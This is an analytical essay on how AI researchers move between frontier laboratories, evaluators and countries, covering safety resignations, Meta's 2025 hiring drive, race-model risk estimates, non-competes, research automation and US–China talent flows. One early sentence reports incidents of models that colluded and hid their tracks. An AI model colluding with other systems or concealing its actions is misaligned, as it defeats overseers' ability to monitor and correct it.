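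Engels moved from DeepMind's safety team to an evaluator. According to 刘 (2026), in *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练*, he turned down offers from both Anthropic and OpenAI. He had long put the chance of losing control of AI above 20%, and recent incidents, including models that colluded and hid their tracks, made him more worried. His choice is better evidence than most resignation letters because he could have joined either of two frontier laboratories, including the company with the strongest reputation for safety, and still chose an evaluator.

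In October David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led its transparency work and overseen the safety reports for twelve releases of frontier models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that Robinson wants laboratories to operate like nuclear power plants. OpenAI usually released a system, found the problems and then added protections. Robinson thought this unsuitable when a single failure could be catastrophic, but his colleagues were so busy with the next release that they had little time to consider a different approach.

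Some researchers have also left over military work. In 2018 about a dozen Google employees resigned over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and thousands more signed a letter against it. Google then decided not to renew the contract. The protest targeted one specific project that Google could give up with little loss, so it is a poor guide to what resignations could achieve against Google's whole AI business. Some of New York Magazine's interviewees, whom the summary does not identify, also objected to military cooperation.

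A person's estimate of AI risk does not reliably predict whether they will leave their company. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what people intend, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Both stayed. Many of those who left already knew about the danger when they joined, and some joined because of it. Their estimates of the risk seem to have changed less than their trust that the company would act on it. A survey limited to the chance of catastrophe would miss this change in trust.

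### How large the departures are

Coxon, Benton and Engels are three of the 20,900 people Zeki counted, or about one in 7,000. Figures from Anthropic's share prospectus suggest that it alone has at least 5,000 staff. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and $6.6 million per employee over the latest twelve months.

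Ordinary turnover could hide even a tenfold increase in resignations over AI's dangers. A laboratory with 2,000 researchers that loses 7% of them a year would lose about 12 a month, and chance alone would often move that number by three or four. Two or three extra departures over an incident would not stand out. Public resignations are therefore a poor measure of how many people leave because of news about AI's dangers. They are also a poor measure of concern, since more than 1,300 laboratory employees signed the July letter on slowing AI development, hundreds of times as many as resigned publicly that summer.

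Departures matter more when the people leaving belong to a small group. The best public count of safety researchers is probably Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. He added up the estimated staff of individual organisations and arrived at about 600 people working full-time on technical safety and 500 on governance and other non-technical work, compared with 300 and 100 in 2022. The totals depend on what counts as safety work, which may or may not include making a chatbot follow instructions more reliably. They are also a year old, and laboratories have grown quickly since.

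On these figures, there are about three technical safety researchers in the world for every 100 researchers and engineers at Zeki's ten companies, and some of those safety researchers work at universities or non-profits. As warnings about AI risk grew louder from 2022 to 2025, the technical safety field grew by about 26% a year, about as fast as DeepMind's research staff but much slower than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. When Benton and Engels moved to METR, the number of safety researchers working for the companies fell, but the total stayed the same.

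### Whether worried researchers should leave

In October 2026 Bengio asked people who put safety first to leave frontier laboratories. He argued that safety teams do not slow the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with their employer's main goal of shipping the next model. He rejected the careful-builder argument, which he said each American company makes about itself, and the similar argument about China. He also said researchers now have somewhere else to go. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero, which he said was short of time and of researchers who put safety first.

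Bengio was recruiting for his own organisation, but the people who disagree with him also have interests. After Anthropic sold shares to the public, the interviewer in CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* noted that the sale had made many employees millionaires or even billionaires. Someone with that much money at stake may find it easy to believe that staying is the responsible choice. The sale could also make leaving easier, since people who can sell their shares no longer need the salary. A wave of departures in 2027 would therefore be hard to attribute to concern about AI risk.

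Bengio also told CBS that safety researchers inside the companies contribute to the danger in some ways. Even successful safety work can do this if a model's unreliability would have delayed its release, because fixing the problem lets the company sell the model sooner and start on a more capable one.

Researchers who stay in their jobs despite the risk usually say that somebody less careful would replace them. Benton reports that many safety researchers he knows feel caught between this concern and the fear that, by continuing, they may take part in enormous harm. Bengio accepts that staff have good reasons to stay, above all because they have far more information and resources than the public.

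Whether a safety researcher should leave an AI company depends partly on who would replace her. Suppose her work removes ten units of danger but adds four by helping the company release models sooner. If her successor would remove only five units and also add four, her departure would increase the danger by five units, so she should leave only if she could remove more than five from outside. If the successor would remove nine, she would need to remove more than one.

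Now suppose Bengio is right and her work adds 12 units, so it does more harm than good. If the company leaves her post empty, her departure makes the world two units safer. If the less careful successor replaces her and also adds 12, her departure still makes the world five units less safe, as before. Whether a safety job does harm on balance therefore matters less than it seems, provided that someone equally helpful to the company fills it.

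The replacement argument is weaker for people who work on capabilities. Coxon's job was to make models better, so an equally able successor would leave the danger about the same. His caution could protect people only if he acted on it at work, for example by refusing a task or raising an alarm. His departure would slow Anthropic only while his post was empty or his successor was learning the job. Anthropic hires 22 researchers for every one who leaves, so the delay would probably be short. The main effect of his resignation was the public attention it drew, which he could have attracted only once.

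Laboratories have plenty of people to choose from. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter on the software industry, lists Google, Meta, Stripe, Microsoft and Amazon among Anthropic's main sources of recruits. Engineers from a payments company like Stripe may be no less cautious than the people they replace, but there is no particular reason to expect that they chose Anthropic out of fear of AI. The pool of experienced safety researchers is much smaller. A company could probably find a good replacement for one of them among the few hundred others, but not for 50 at once. A mass departure would therefore put more pressure on the company than the same number of separate resignations, and would leave its systems with less protection if it carried on regardless.

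The possibility of leaving can also give employees influence while they stay. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin wants staff to object loudly inside their companies and sometimes to quit and speak out. He argues that companies fear their employees will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and recruit talented people. This works only if executives believe that some objectors will leave. Kokotajlo's experience suggests that otherwise leaders will listen politely and change nothing. Hubinger and Marks may have had more effect by agreeing with Coxon in public while keeping their jobs, since a company cannot easily dismiss its own safety leaders as disgruntled former staff.

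OpenAI's experience after 2024 gives some support to both sides. The company dissolved Leike's team after he and Sutskever left, so their departure does not seem to have strengthened safety work there. But Leike left because the team had not achieved what they wanted while they were there. Robinson stayed another two years, helped write OpenAI's framework for judging dangerous capabilities, and then resigned because there was hardly any time for fundamental changes. One company's history cannot show what would have happened if Leike had stayed or Robinson had left earlier.

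Several kinds of record could narrow the disagreement. Besides what happens to vacated posts, the most informative would be laboratories' records of how often safety staff asked for a delay, a restriction or more computing power, and how often they got it. If safety staff regularly changed what the company released, following Bengio's advice would mean losing that influence. If managers refused nearly every request that threatened a launch date, staying would achieve much less than the stayers hope. The records would also have to show who made the successful requests, because a senior researcher's influence may be poor evidence of how much a junior colleague would have.

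According to 刘, METR has tested the strongest internal models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, with access to the models' full written reasoning, so a safety researcher who leaves an AI company for METR may lose less access than one who joins a university. But that access depends on the companies' permission, and an evaluator that finds a serious problem cannot stop a release. Evaluators are likely to be most useful where someone inside the company wants to hear their findings and has the authority to act on them, so a researcher who joins METR may still depend on former colleagues who stayed.

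## How competition for researchers affects the pace between companies

When a researcher moves from one frontier laboratory to another, the old laboratory loses her labour, but both can have her knowledge. Her former colleagues still know which training methods worked and which failed after months of expensive effort, and her new colleagues can now learn this from her. Her contract may forbid her to pass on trade secrets, but nobody can stop her from avoiding an approach she has seen fail. A move can therefore narrow the gap between two competitors even if the old laboratory replaces her the next day.

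When a researcher joins a lagging company, the leader's margin shrinks, which in most race models makes the leader less careful, but the gap may widen if she joins the leader instead. Many of the moves in Zeki's data were to Anthropic, which was already near the front, so ordinary job changes may have widened gaps as often as they closed them.

The contest model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives a rough idea of what one recruit could be worth. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a given rival to commercial leadership by about 1.08, and a full year multiplies them by 2.5. If three laboratories are level and one hires a researcher whose knowledge saves it three months, its chance of becoming the leader rises from 33% to about 38%. If leadership is worth $100 billion, the recruit is worth about $5 billion to that laboratory, and each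 rival loses about $2.6 billion. These figures are only illustrative, because Gan chose how much a head start improves the odds to fit an assumed speed of research. But they show how very large pay offers can make sense to each company even when the industry gains little from the move.

### Meta's recruitment in 2025

Meta is the clearest example of a company trying to catch up by hiring. Its Llama 4 models had not met expectations, according to Mora's *Zuckerberg Is So Concerned About AI Progress at Meta*, which cites Bloomberg. SiliconANGLE's *Meta reportedly forming superintelligence lab amid Llama 4 Behemoth delays* (2025) reported that the largest version, Behemoth, was late. In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek had also released R1, which performed nearly as well as the best models but cost much less to train. CTech reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was frustrated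 with his company's progress, and that a shortage of elite researchers was one of its main problems.

According to *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem* (Goldman, 2025), Zuckerberg planned a new team of about 50 people and was reportedly recruiting for it himself at his homes in Lake Tahoe and Palo Alto. Fortune (2025) reported that he announced the team in a memo on 30 June, naming 11 researchers hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

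Zuckerberg opened the memo, which Fortune (2025) published in full, by writing that AI progress was accelerating and superintelligence was "coming into sight". He added that he would do what it took for Meta to lead. Together with the disappointment over Llama 4 and the surprise of DeepSeek's R1, this suggests that news about AI capabilities and rivals prompted Meta's hiring drive. The reported causes do not include news about AI's dangers.

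The size of the pay offers is uncertain. Fortune called offers of $100 million "rumored". Information Age described reports of packages worth $300 million, partly in Meta shares, and of at least ten very high offers to OpenAI staff. A Meta spokesperson said the size and structure of the packages had been misrepresented. Even $100 million would be 80 times the $1.25 million a year that Facebook reportedly offered one of OpenAI's founding researchers in 2016, although a package may cover several years.

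Besides offering money, Zuckerberg reportedly told recruits that they would not have to worry about running out of resources, at a time when some OpenAI staff wanted more computing power than they had. A company that has fallen behind but has plenty of chips can therefore attract researchers who want more computing power than a leading laboratory can give them.

OpenAI responded to Meta's recruiting within days. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote to staff that he felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something. He and Sam Altman were talking to employees who had offers from Meta, and the company was "recalibrating" pay, according to Entrepreneur's *‘I’ll Fight to Keep Every One of You’*. The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent* reports that OpenAI was also introducing incentives to keep people for longer, though Chen insisted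 there were limits. Neither report shows that OpenAI brought forward a release because of Meta's hiring.

A bidding war for researchers need not speed up research. If the number of experienced researchers is fixed for a year or two, higher pay mostly moves money from shareholders to researchers. The pace changes only if researchers move to where they are more productive, if their knowledge spreads, or if higher salaries leave less money for other things, such as safety work.

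Meta also had trouble using the people it had hired. By late August it was splitting its AI group into four teams, its fourth overhaul in six months, according to *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*. Some recruits had already left, and the new leadership had stopped working towards a public release of Behemoth. Fortune (2025) described the operation as having thousands of engineers, scientists and product managers. Eleven researchers can bring a lot of know-how into such an organisation, but it will absorb that know-how slowly if it keeps changing who works with whom.

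Hiring may still be a safer way to catch up than unsafe development. In the game that Fernández Domingos and Han ran, a player who had fallen behind could gain ground only by developing unsafely. A rich company can hire experts instead and keep its precautions. The danger then comes mainly from how the leading company reacts.

### Buying companies and starting new ones

Meta's largest payment went to Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI models. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, according to O'Brien (2025), *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*. Several of Wang's colleagues were expected to follow him. Investors had valued Scale at $13.8 billion in its previous funding round, according to SiliconANGLE, so the same stake would then have cost about $6.8 billion. The extra $7.5 billion is a rough ceiling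 on what Meta paid for Wang and his colleagues, since the business had probably grown by then and Meta may also have valued Scale's data.

In 2024, Microsoft hired the founders of the chatbot company Inflection, Google hired those of Character.AI, and each paid to license the start-up's technology. Such deals can ease a race by removing a struggling competitor, but they also strengthen the buyer, which can intensify it. If the start-up was far behind and the buyer was in second place, the leader will notice the buyer's gain more than the start-up's exit.

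Researchers who leave to found companies take know-how out of a large laboratory and add a competitor. Fear of AI helped produce Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, but founders no longer need that motive. When Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, started Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, news of what AI could do had already convinced ordinary investors that a small team from a leading laboratory was worth backing. Founders' intentions also do not bind their employees or co-founders. Daniel Gross, who co-founded Safe Superintelligence, left it for Meta in the summer of 2025.

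### Non-compete rules in California and Britain

A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for a set time after leaving. California law voids almost all such clauses, so a researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic can resign and join a rival immediately. English courts enforce a clause if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, held some staff in Britain to non-competes of up to a year.

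A non-compete that makes a researcher wait a year before joining a rival should reduce the value of what she knows, because her old laboratory will have made further progress and her new one may have made the same discoveries itself. The wait should also make her less attractive to a company in a hurry. If so, non-competes help a leading company keep its lead, which may allow it to be more careful. They also stop a worried researcher from moving quickly to a laboratory she considers safer, and weaken the threat of resignation that gives staff some influence over their employer.

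Company-wide figures cannot show how large these effects are. DeepMind kept a larger share of its recruits for two years than OpenAI did, as expected if non-competes discourage departures, but a slightly smaller share than Anthropic, which cannot enforce such clauses in California. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures also fell steeply between 2023 and 2026 despite its non-competes.

A better comparison would be between DeepMind staff doing similar work in London and California. Meta's hiring drive improved the outside offers available to both groups at about the same time. If departures to rivals rose much more in California, non-competes would be a likely reason, although Londoners also have fewer frontier laboratories nearby and may need a visa to move. Public profiles could mislead here too, since someone being paid to sit out a non-compete may still list DeepMind as their employer.

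### One strong leader or many close rivals

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, more of it goes into speed. Experienced AI researchers are much like such a pool in the short run, because training new ones takes years and anyone who joins a start-up has to leave other work.

A simple contest, which is not the paper's own model, shows why the division matters. Suppose a firm's chance of arriving first equals its share of the resources the industry devotes to speed. A firm with no rivals gains nothing in the contest by devoting more resources to speed. If one of two equal firms adds resources worth 1% of the industry total, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5 percentage points. With ten equal firms, the same addition raises its chance by about 0.9 points. With more rivals, more of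 each gain comes at other firms' expense.

The paper also finds that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race to achieve AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value. With fewer competitors, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI, even after allowing for the risk. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. An executive in this position could sincerely want regulation that binds everyone and still invest billions to move faster.

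Extra resources for every firm always bring AGI sooner, but they make it less likely to end in catastrophe when the industry is below the same cutoff and more likely when it is above. By this reasoning, a programme that trained thousands of new AI researchers could reduce the risk per system in an industry with few competitors and increase it in a crowded one. The paper also finds that a cautious public project can sometimes help. Such a project would have to hire from the same pool of researchers, so it might slow private laboratories by taking some of their staff as well as by changing their incentives.

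Mattias Polborn, the third author, had reached a nearly opposite result about the number of competitors in an earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025). In its model, each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, and the loosest restriction anyone chooses determines the chance of catastrophe. A player who is more careful than the others gives up some chance of winning and makes nobody safer. In equilibrium, all players are therefore equally reckless, and the player who values winning most determines how reckless they can be.

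If this is right, a company that badly wants to win can lower everyone's standards once it has the staff to compete. A recruitment drive could then do harm even if it left the number of competitors unchanged.

Polborn finds that one developer is safest and two rivals are usually the worst case. The pressure to loosen restrictions is proportional to

(*N* − 1)*π* / [*N*(*N* + *π*)],

where *N* is the number of players and *π* is the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe. At *π* = 0.5, this gives 0.10 for two players, 0.095 for three and 0.073 for five. But at *π* = 4 it gives 0.33, 0.38 and 0.36. Two rivals are the worst case only if *π* is below 1, meaning that players want to win less than they want to avoid a catastrophe.

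The two results differ partly because of what a new competitor brings. In Polborn's earlier model, a newcomer has its own full-strength technology and takes nothing from the others, so the contest grows and any one player's extra recklessness matters less. When firms share a fixed pool, a newcomer makes the firms smaller without enlarging the contest. A laboratory founded by people leaving OpenAI or DeepMind is closer to the second case, though it may also bring in new money and chips.

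Gan's model gives each new laboratory its own computing power, as Polborn's gives each player its own technology, yet it still finds that more competitors mean more risk:

| Competing laboratories | Computing power spent on capability research | Time to AI that outperforms experts in every field | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
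| Four or five | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These figures are based on the assumption that the total danger stays the same when the same amount of research is spread over more laboratories. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, each may do less research as the number of laboratories grows, but Gan finds that the total risk still rises from one laboratory to five.

Research talent could be highly concentrated even though the AI industry looks fragmented by the usual measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. The index adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI supply chains, puts it at about 490 for developers of frontier models in 2025, equivalent to some 20 developers of equal size. By usage on one platform that gives access to many models, it is about 1,150, equivalent to nearly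 nine. Both are well below the paper's threshold of 1,800 for concentration. But the first figure's sample includes 164 models released in one year, so it must extend well beyond the few leading laboratories, and neither index measures where the best researchers work.

Concentrating talent in one laboratory makes it easier for that laboratory to be careful, but does not ensure that it will be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against those that prioritize speed. A clear leader can more easily accept that disadvantage, but it can also use its lead to grow faster. OpenAI's founders feared what a single winner might do with AI that worked perfectly. The case for concentration therefore depends on which company leads and who can hold it to its promises.

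### When AI does more of the research

Competition for researchers matters less if laboratories no longer need many people. In September 2026 Anthropic reported, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that its model Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. The figure also measures Claude's share of the work rather than of the progress, and the tasks easiest to hand over may not be the ones that were slowing the laboratory down.

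Other evidence suggests that people still limit the pace. That same month, OpenAI announced in "Research acceleration" that it had built an automated research intern. It can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still decide what to work on. According to Help Net Security (2026), more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the projects rejected both results. Two projects are a small sample, but the results suggest that judgement is scarcer than programming skill.

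Partial automation may make skill at choosing experiments more valuable. Suppose AI takes over 26% of a laboratory's work completely and people are the only limit on the rest. The same staff can then support 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as much research. If AI takes over 90%, they can support ten times as much, and losing one of the few people who choose the right experiments loses the laboratory ten times as much research as before. Competition for the best researchers could therefore intensify while laboratories need fewer of the others.

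Once AI can also choose the experiments, computing power and access to the best internal model should matter more than staff. Gan's model of this later period includes no researchers. In it, a laboratory's speed depends on how much its models help and on its chips, which bring diminishing returns. A laboratory that halved the computing power it gave to research would take 22 months instead of 18. A company in Meta's position would gain little labour by hiring a rival's staff, because they would have to leave behind the internal models that did much of their work. Their know-how could still be valuable, since one sentence about a training method might save months of computing.

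Automation would also weaken researchers' influence over their employers, because executives who expect AI to do a team's work within a year have less reason to give in when the team's members threaten to resign.

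## How the distribution of AI researchers affects the United States and China

A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic changes the balance between two companies but stays in the American industry. If she joins a company in Beijing instead, her knowledge goes to another country. The United States and China both worry about such moves and have changed their rules on who may enter or leave.

### Where leading researchers studied and where they work

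The best-known statistics count researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a large annual AI conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) treated them as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers and used the country of their first degree to estimate where they came from. The estimate is rough, since someone born in Shanghai who went to college in Ohio counts as American.

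After the think tank MacroPolo closed in 2025, the Carnegie Endowment continued its series. Carnegie's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) covers more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference. The Economist separately traced nearly 4,000 authors from 600 randomly chosen papers at the same conference. La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA* and City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* report The Economist's results. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) repeats the 2019 figures from MacroPolo's first edition.

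| Conference | Who counted | First degree from China | Work in the United States | Work in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | MacroPolo | 29% | 59% | 11% |
| 2022 | MacroPolo | 47% | 42% | 28% |
| 2022 | Carnegie Endowment | 46% | 46% | 27% |
| 2025 | The Economist, via La Nación and City AM | 50% | 32% | 37% |
| 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | 57% | 34% | 41% |

Both counts for 2025 show more authors working in China than in the United States, whereas in 2022 more worked in the United States. But the two counts differ by seven percentage points on the share of authors who took their first degree in China. A difference that large would rarely occur by chance in samples of this size, so the researchers probably classified people differently. Differences of three or four points between editions may therefore mean little.

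The American share has fallen, but the American research community has not shrunk. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,823 in 2025. If the number of authors per paper had stayed the same, the number of authors working in the United States would have more than doubled, and the number in China would have grown about fifteenfold. The group counted as "leading" is also much larger than it was in 2019. The United States was still far ahead in 2022 on MacroPolo's stricter measure, which covers roughly the top 2% of researchers.

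NeurIPS also misses much of the work at frontier laboratories because they keep it secret. Google was the top institution in 2022 and Peking University in 2025, perhaps partly because Google now publishes less. Staff lists help fill this gap. The Economist found that 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, who included marketing and design staff, had a degree from a Chinese institution. According to a leaked list, half of the researchers Meta first named to its superintelligence team came from China.

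### How a small change in who stays alters the totals

For its 2025 sample of authors, the Carnegie Endowment reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures compare where the authors studied with where they now work, so they don't measure how many people moved in 2025. The Chinese loss is about 16% of the sample, the difference between the 57% who took a first degree in China and the 41% who work there. Some of these people may have left China 20 years ago. The report also finds 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022, but this ratio doesn't measure yearly movement either.

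The share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. If the 2025 share had been one percentage point lower, with those researchers working in the United States instead and everything else unchanged, 0.57% of all authors would have been in the United States rather than China. This would have changed the gap between the two countries' shares of authors by 1.14 percentage points.

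| Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | All authors working in China | All authors working in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 57% (the 2022 share) | 34% | 41% |
| 63% | 38% | 37% |
| 69% (the 2025 share) | 41% | 34% |
| 85% | 50% | 25% |

If the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in China had stayed at its 2022 level, the United States would still have led by about as much as it now trails. Some researchers who leave China go to countries other than the United States, so the American figures would change slightly less than shown here. The last row matches a projection by The Economist that researchers in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one in 2028 if the trend of the past decade continues. If Chinese-origin researchers remained 57% of the total, 85% of them would have to work in China to reach that ratio.

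By a rough calculation from The Economist's figures, more frequent returns from abroad explain about six points of the roughly 35-point rise in the share of researchers with a Chinese first degree who work in China. Most of the rest comes from people who stayed for graduate school. About three-fifths of these researchers continued their studies in China. Of those who took a postgraduate degree abroad, 28% had returned by 2025, compared with 12% in 2019. So of every 100 researchers, about 40 went abroad and 11 of them came back. At the 2019 rate, only five would have returned.

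Researchers who had already settled in the United States have mostly remained. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still there, ten had gone to China and three elsewhere. That is a loss of about 2.3% a year, whereas SignalFire's figures imply that OpenAI lost about 18% of its recruits each year. Because the sample is small, the true share still in the country could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%. CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.* reports that through 2018, a similar share of Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States, nine in ten, stayed for at least five years.

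Ten people can still matter a lot. One of them, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in China in 2023. Moonshot's Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download, and many American start-ups build on them.

### What DeepSeek's staff can and cannot show

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an analysis by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Among those who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70% had ended up in China. This figure does not contradict the high American stay rates, because it cannot show how likely a Chinese researcher in the United States is to return. Johnston and Zegart started from people who had written papers for a Chinese company, so they were bound to find most of them in China. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is better suited to estimating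 return rates because it starts from people who were in the United States.

The DeepSeek data are more useful for showing how much a strong laboratory depends on foreign training. Of the 271 authors whose affiliations Johnston and Zegart could establish, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, and another 80 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* therefore goes too far in describing DeepSeek's team as entirely educated in China. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, so foreign experience may be more common among the team's core members than among the rest.

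Many of these American connections were brief. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Johnston and Zegart's earlier study of 223 authors, found that 63% of those with American ties had spent just one year in the United States. A one-year visitor may learn a valuable method or make useful contacts, but most of her education took place elsewhere. If the United States had refused entry to all of them, DeepSeek would have lost some experience but kept most of its staff.

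### American rules on entry and research security

The United States began making entry harder for Chinese researchers well before the current competition over AI. From 2018, visa delays and talk of a complete ban on Chinese students left many unsure whether they could finish their degrees. Prosecutors indicted a number of Chinese researchers, though many of the cases failed. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the American government had racially profiled them. Carnegie Endowment's *Trump-Era Policies Toward Chinese STEM Talent* describes how immigration and national security measures combined to restrict entry. One of these measures, a June 2020 order, suspended entry for certain Chinese students and researchers. The successor to MacroPolo's tracker still cites that order as a reason more people stay in China.

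In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked for records of researchers' ties to Chinese institutions. That September President Trump imposed, for an initial twelve months, a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B visa, which employers use to hire skilled foreigners. A laboratory that pays researchers millions can afford the fee far more easily than a start-up or a university. The fee could therefore concentrate foreign talent in the largest companies even if it reduced the total number of foreign researchers in the country.

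The effects of suspicion and visa trouble are hard to measure. The nearly unchanged stay rate suggests that they did not drive out many people who were already established. They may have discouraged students from coming, but better jobs and universities in China would have had the same effect.

Indian researchers are a rough comparison group, because they also need American visas but do not face the same accusations of spying. MacroPolo found that nearly all leading Indian researchers went abroad in 2019, while a fifth stayed in India to work in 2022. The share of leading researchers of all nationalities who worked outside their home country fell from 55% to 42% over the same three years. The pandemic had closed many borders, and AI industries had grown in several countries. Hostility between the United States and China therefore probably explains only part of the change in where Chinese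 researchers work.

The 2025 conference came too early to show the effect of the latest rules, because researchers submitted their papers in May, four months before the H-1B fee. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) also cautions that recent visa limits and research funding cuts may not yet appear in the data. Data from the 2026 and 2027 conferences should be more informative, especially if analysts report first-year doctoral students separately from people who moved years ago.

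### Chinese recruitment and limits on travel

China has been trying to attract researchers while making it harder for some of its own to leave. It has introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants over the past two years, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Its Qiming Plan for bringing back talented researchers offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research money and help with housing.

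These programmes have had little visible success with foreigners. Of all authors, 57% took a first degree in China, and 69% of that group work there. They make up 39% of all authors, and so account for nearly all of the 41% who work in China. Only about one in 25 researchers there took a first degree elsewhere, and some of those are probably Chinese citizens who studied abroad. The same calculation suggests that about two-thirds of researchers in the United States took a first degree in another country.

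Recruitment may have worked better with Chinese researchers abroad. But even if government programmes caused every additional return since 2019, they would account for only the roughly six points calculated earlier. The real effect is probably smaller, since young researchers who had returned told The Economist about a strong job market, interesting opportunities and being near their families. Some still thought the United States had better research conditions.

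China has also tightened its travel controls several times since 2025, when officials told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. In 2026 the government began requiring some AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad, selecting them for their importance to the country as well as their seniority or employer, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. By late September it had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain executives in AI and chip companies, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. All of this comes from anonymous sources, and the number of people who need approval is not publicly known.

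Since 15 September 2026, Chinese authorities have been able to stop citizens from leaving the country if they violate technology-transfer rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to Los Angeles Times' *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026). Bans for some other offences last from six months to three years, but Macau Daily Times' *China tightens exit controls, citing security and fraud risks* reports that the technology provision sets no maximum. China's internet regulator says that ordinary travellers have nothing to fear. But a trade lawyer told the Financial Times that the wording gives officials considerable discretion and a clearer way to ban people who work at private companies from leaving.

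The authorities had reportedly already barred two founders of Manus from leaving China while investigating Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI company, which had moved from China to Singapore. China blocked the purchase in April 2026.

The controls could increase or reduce the number of researchers in China. They keep some people in the country who would otherwise have left, but they also give engineers who expect to become important enough to need permission a reason to leave before then. Researchers abroad may also decide not to return because they might find it hard to leave again. Chinese technology companies might therefore retain more senior staff but attract fewer junior staff. Nobody has yet measured either effect.

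### Fear of AI and hostility between states

A researcher who fears that AI will kill everyone has little reason to move between the United States and China, since she would be in danger in either country. She might move if she thought one of them was more careful, but the returnees The Economist interviewed did not give this as a reason. Fear of AI is more likely to make people change employer or leave the industry. A non-profit such as Bengio's LawZero could draw some worried researchers across borders, but they would then be leaving the race between the two powers.

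Hostility between states can also affect where researchers choose to work. A Chinese researcher in California may feel that her colleagues suspect her, or that her employer treats her country as an enemy. At American AI meetings, some Chinese researchers feel they need to explain that they are not corporate spies. A researcher in this position may have a strong reason to leave even if she thinks AI is safe.

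Yao Shunyu, who had worked on Claude, left Anthropic in 2025. He wrote that he strongly disagreed with the company's statements about China and that this was about 40% of his reason for leaving. Because he objected to how Anthropic talked about his country, his case is poor evidence that concern about AI risk leads researchers to change jobs. He joined Google DeepMind, so his move did not change the balance of researchers between the United States and China. A different researcher named Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent and appears in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

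Warnings about AI's dangers may still have contributed indirectly to such departures. Companies that warn about powerful AI often add that a hostile government must not get it first. A Chinese employee who agrees that AI is dangerous may resent that addition. A survey could separate the effects of the two messages by showing researchers a warning about AI accidents, a warning about China, or both, and asking where they would want to work.

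### How talent figures become an argument for speed

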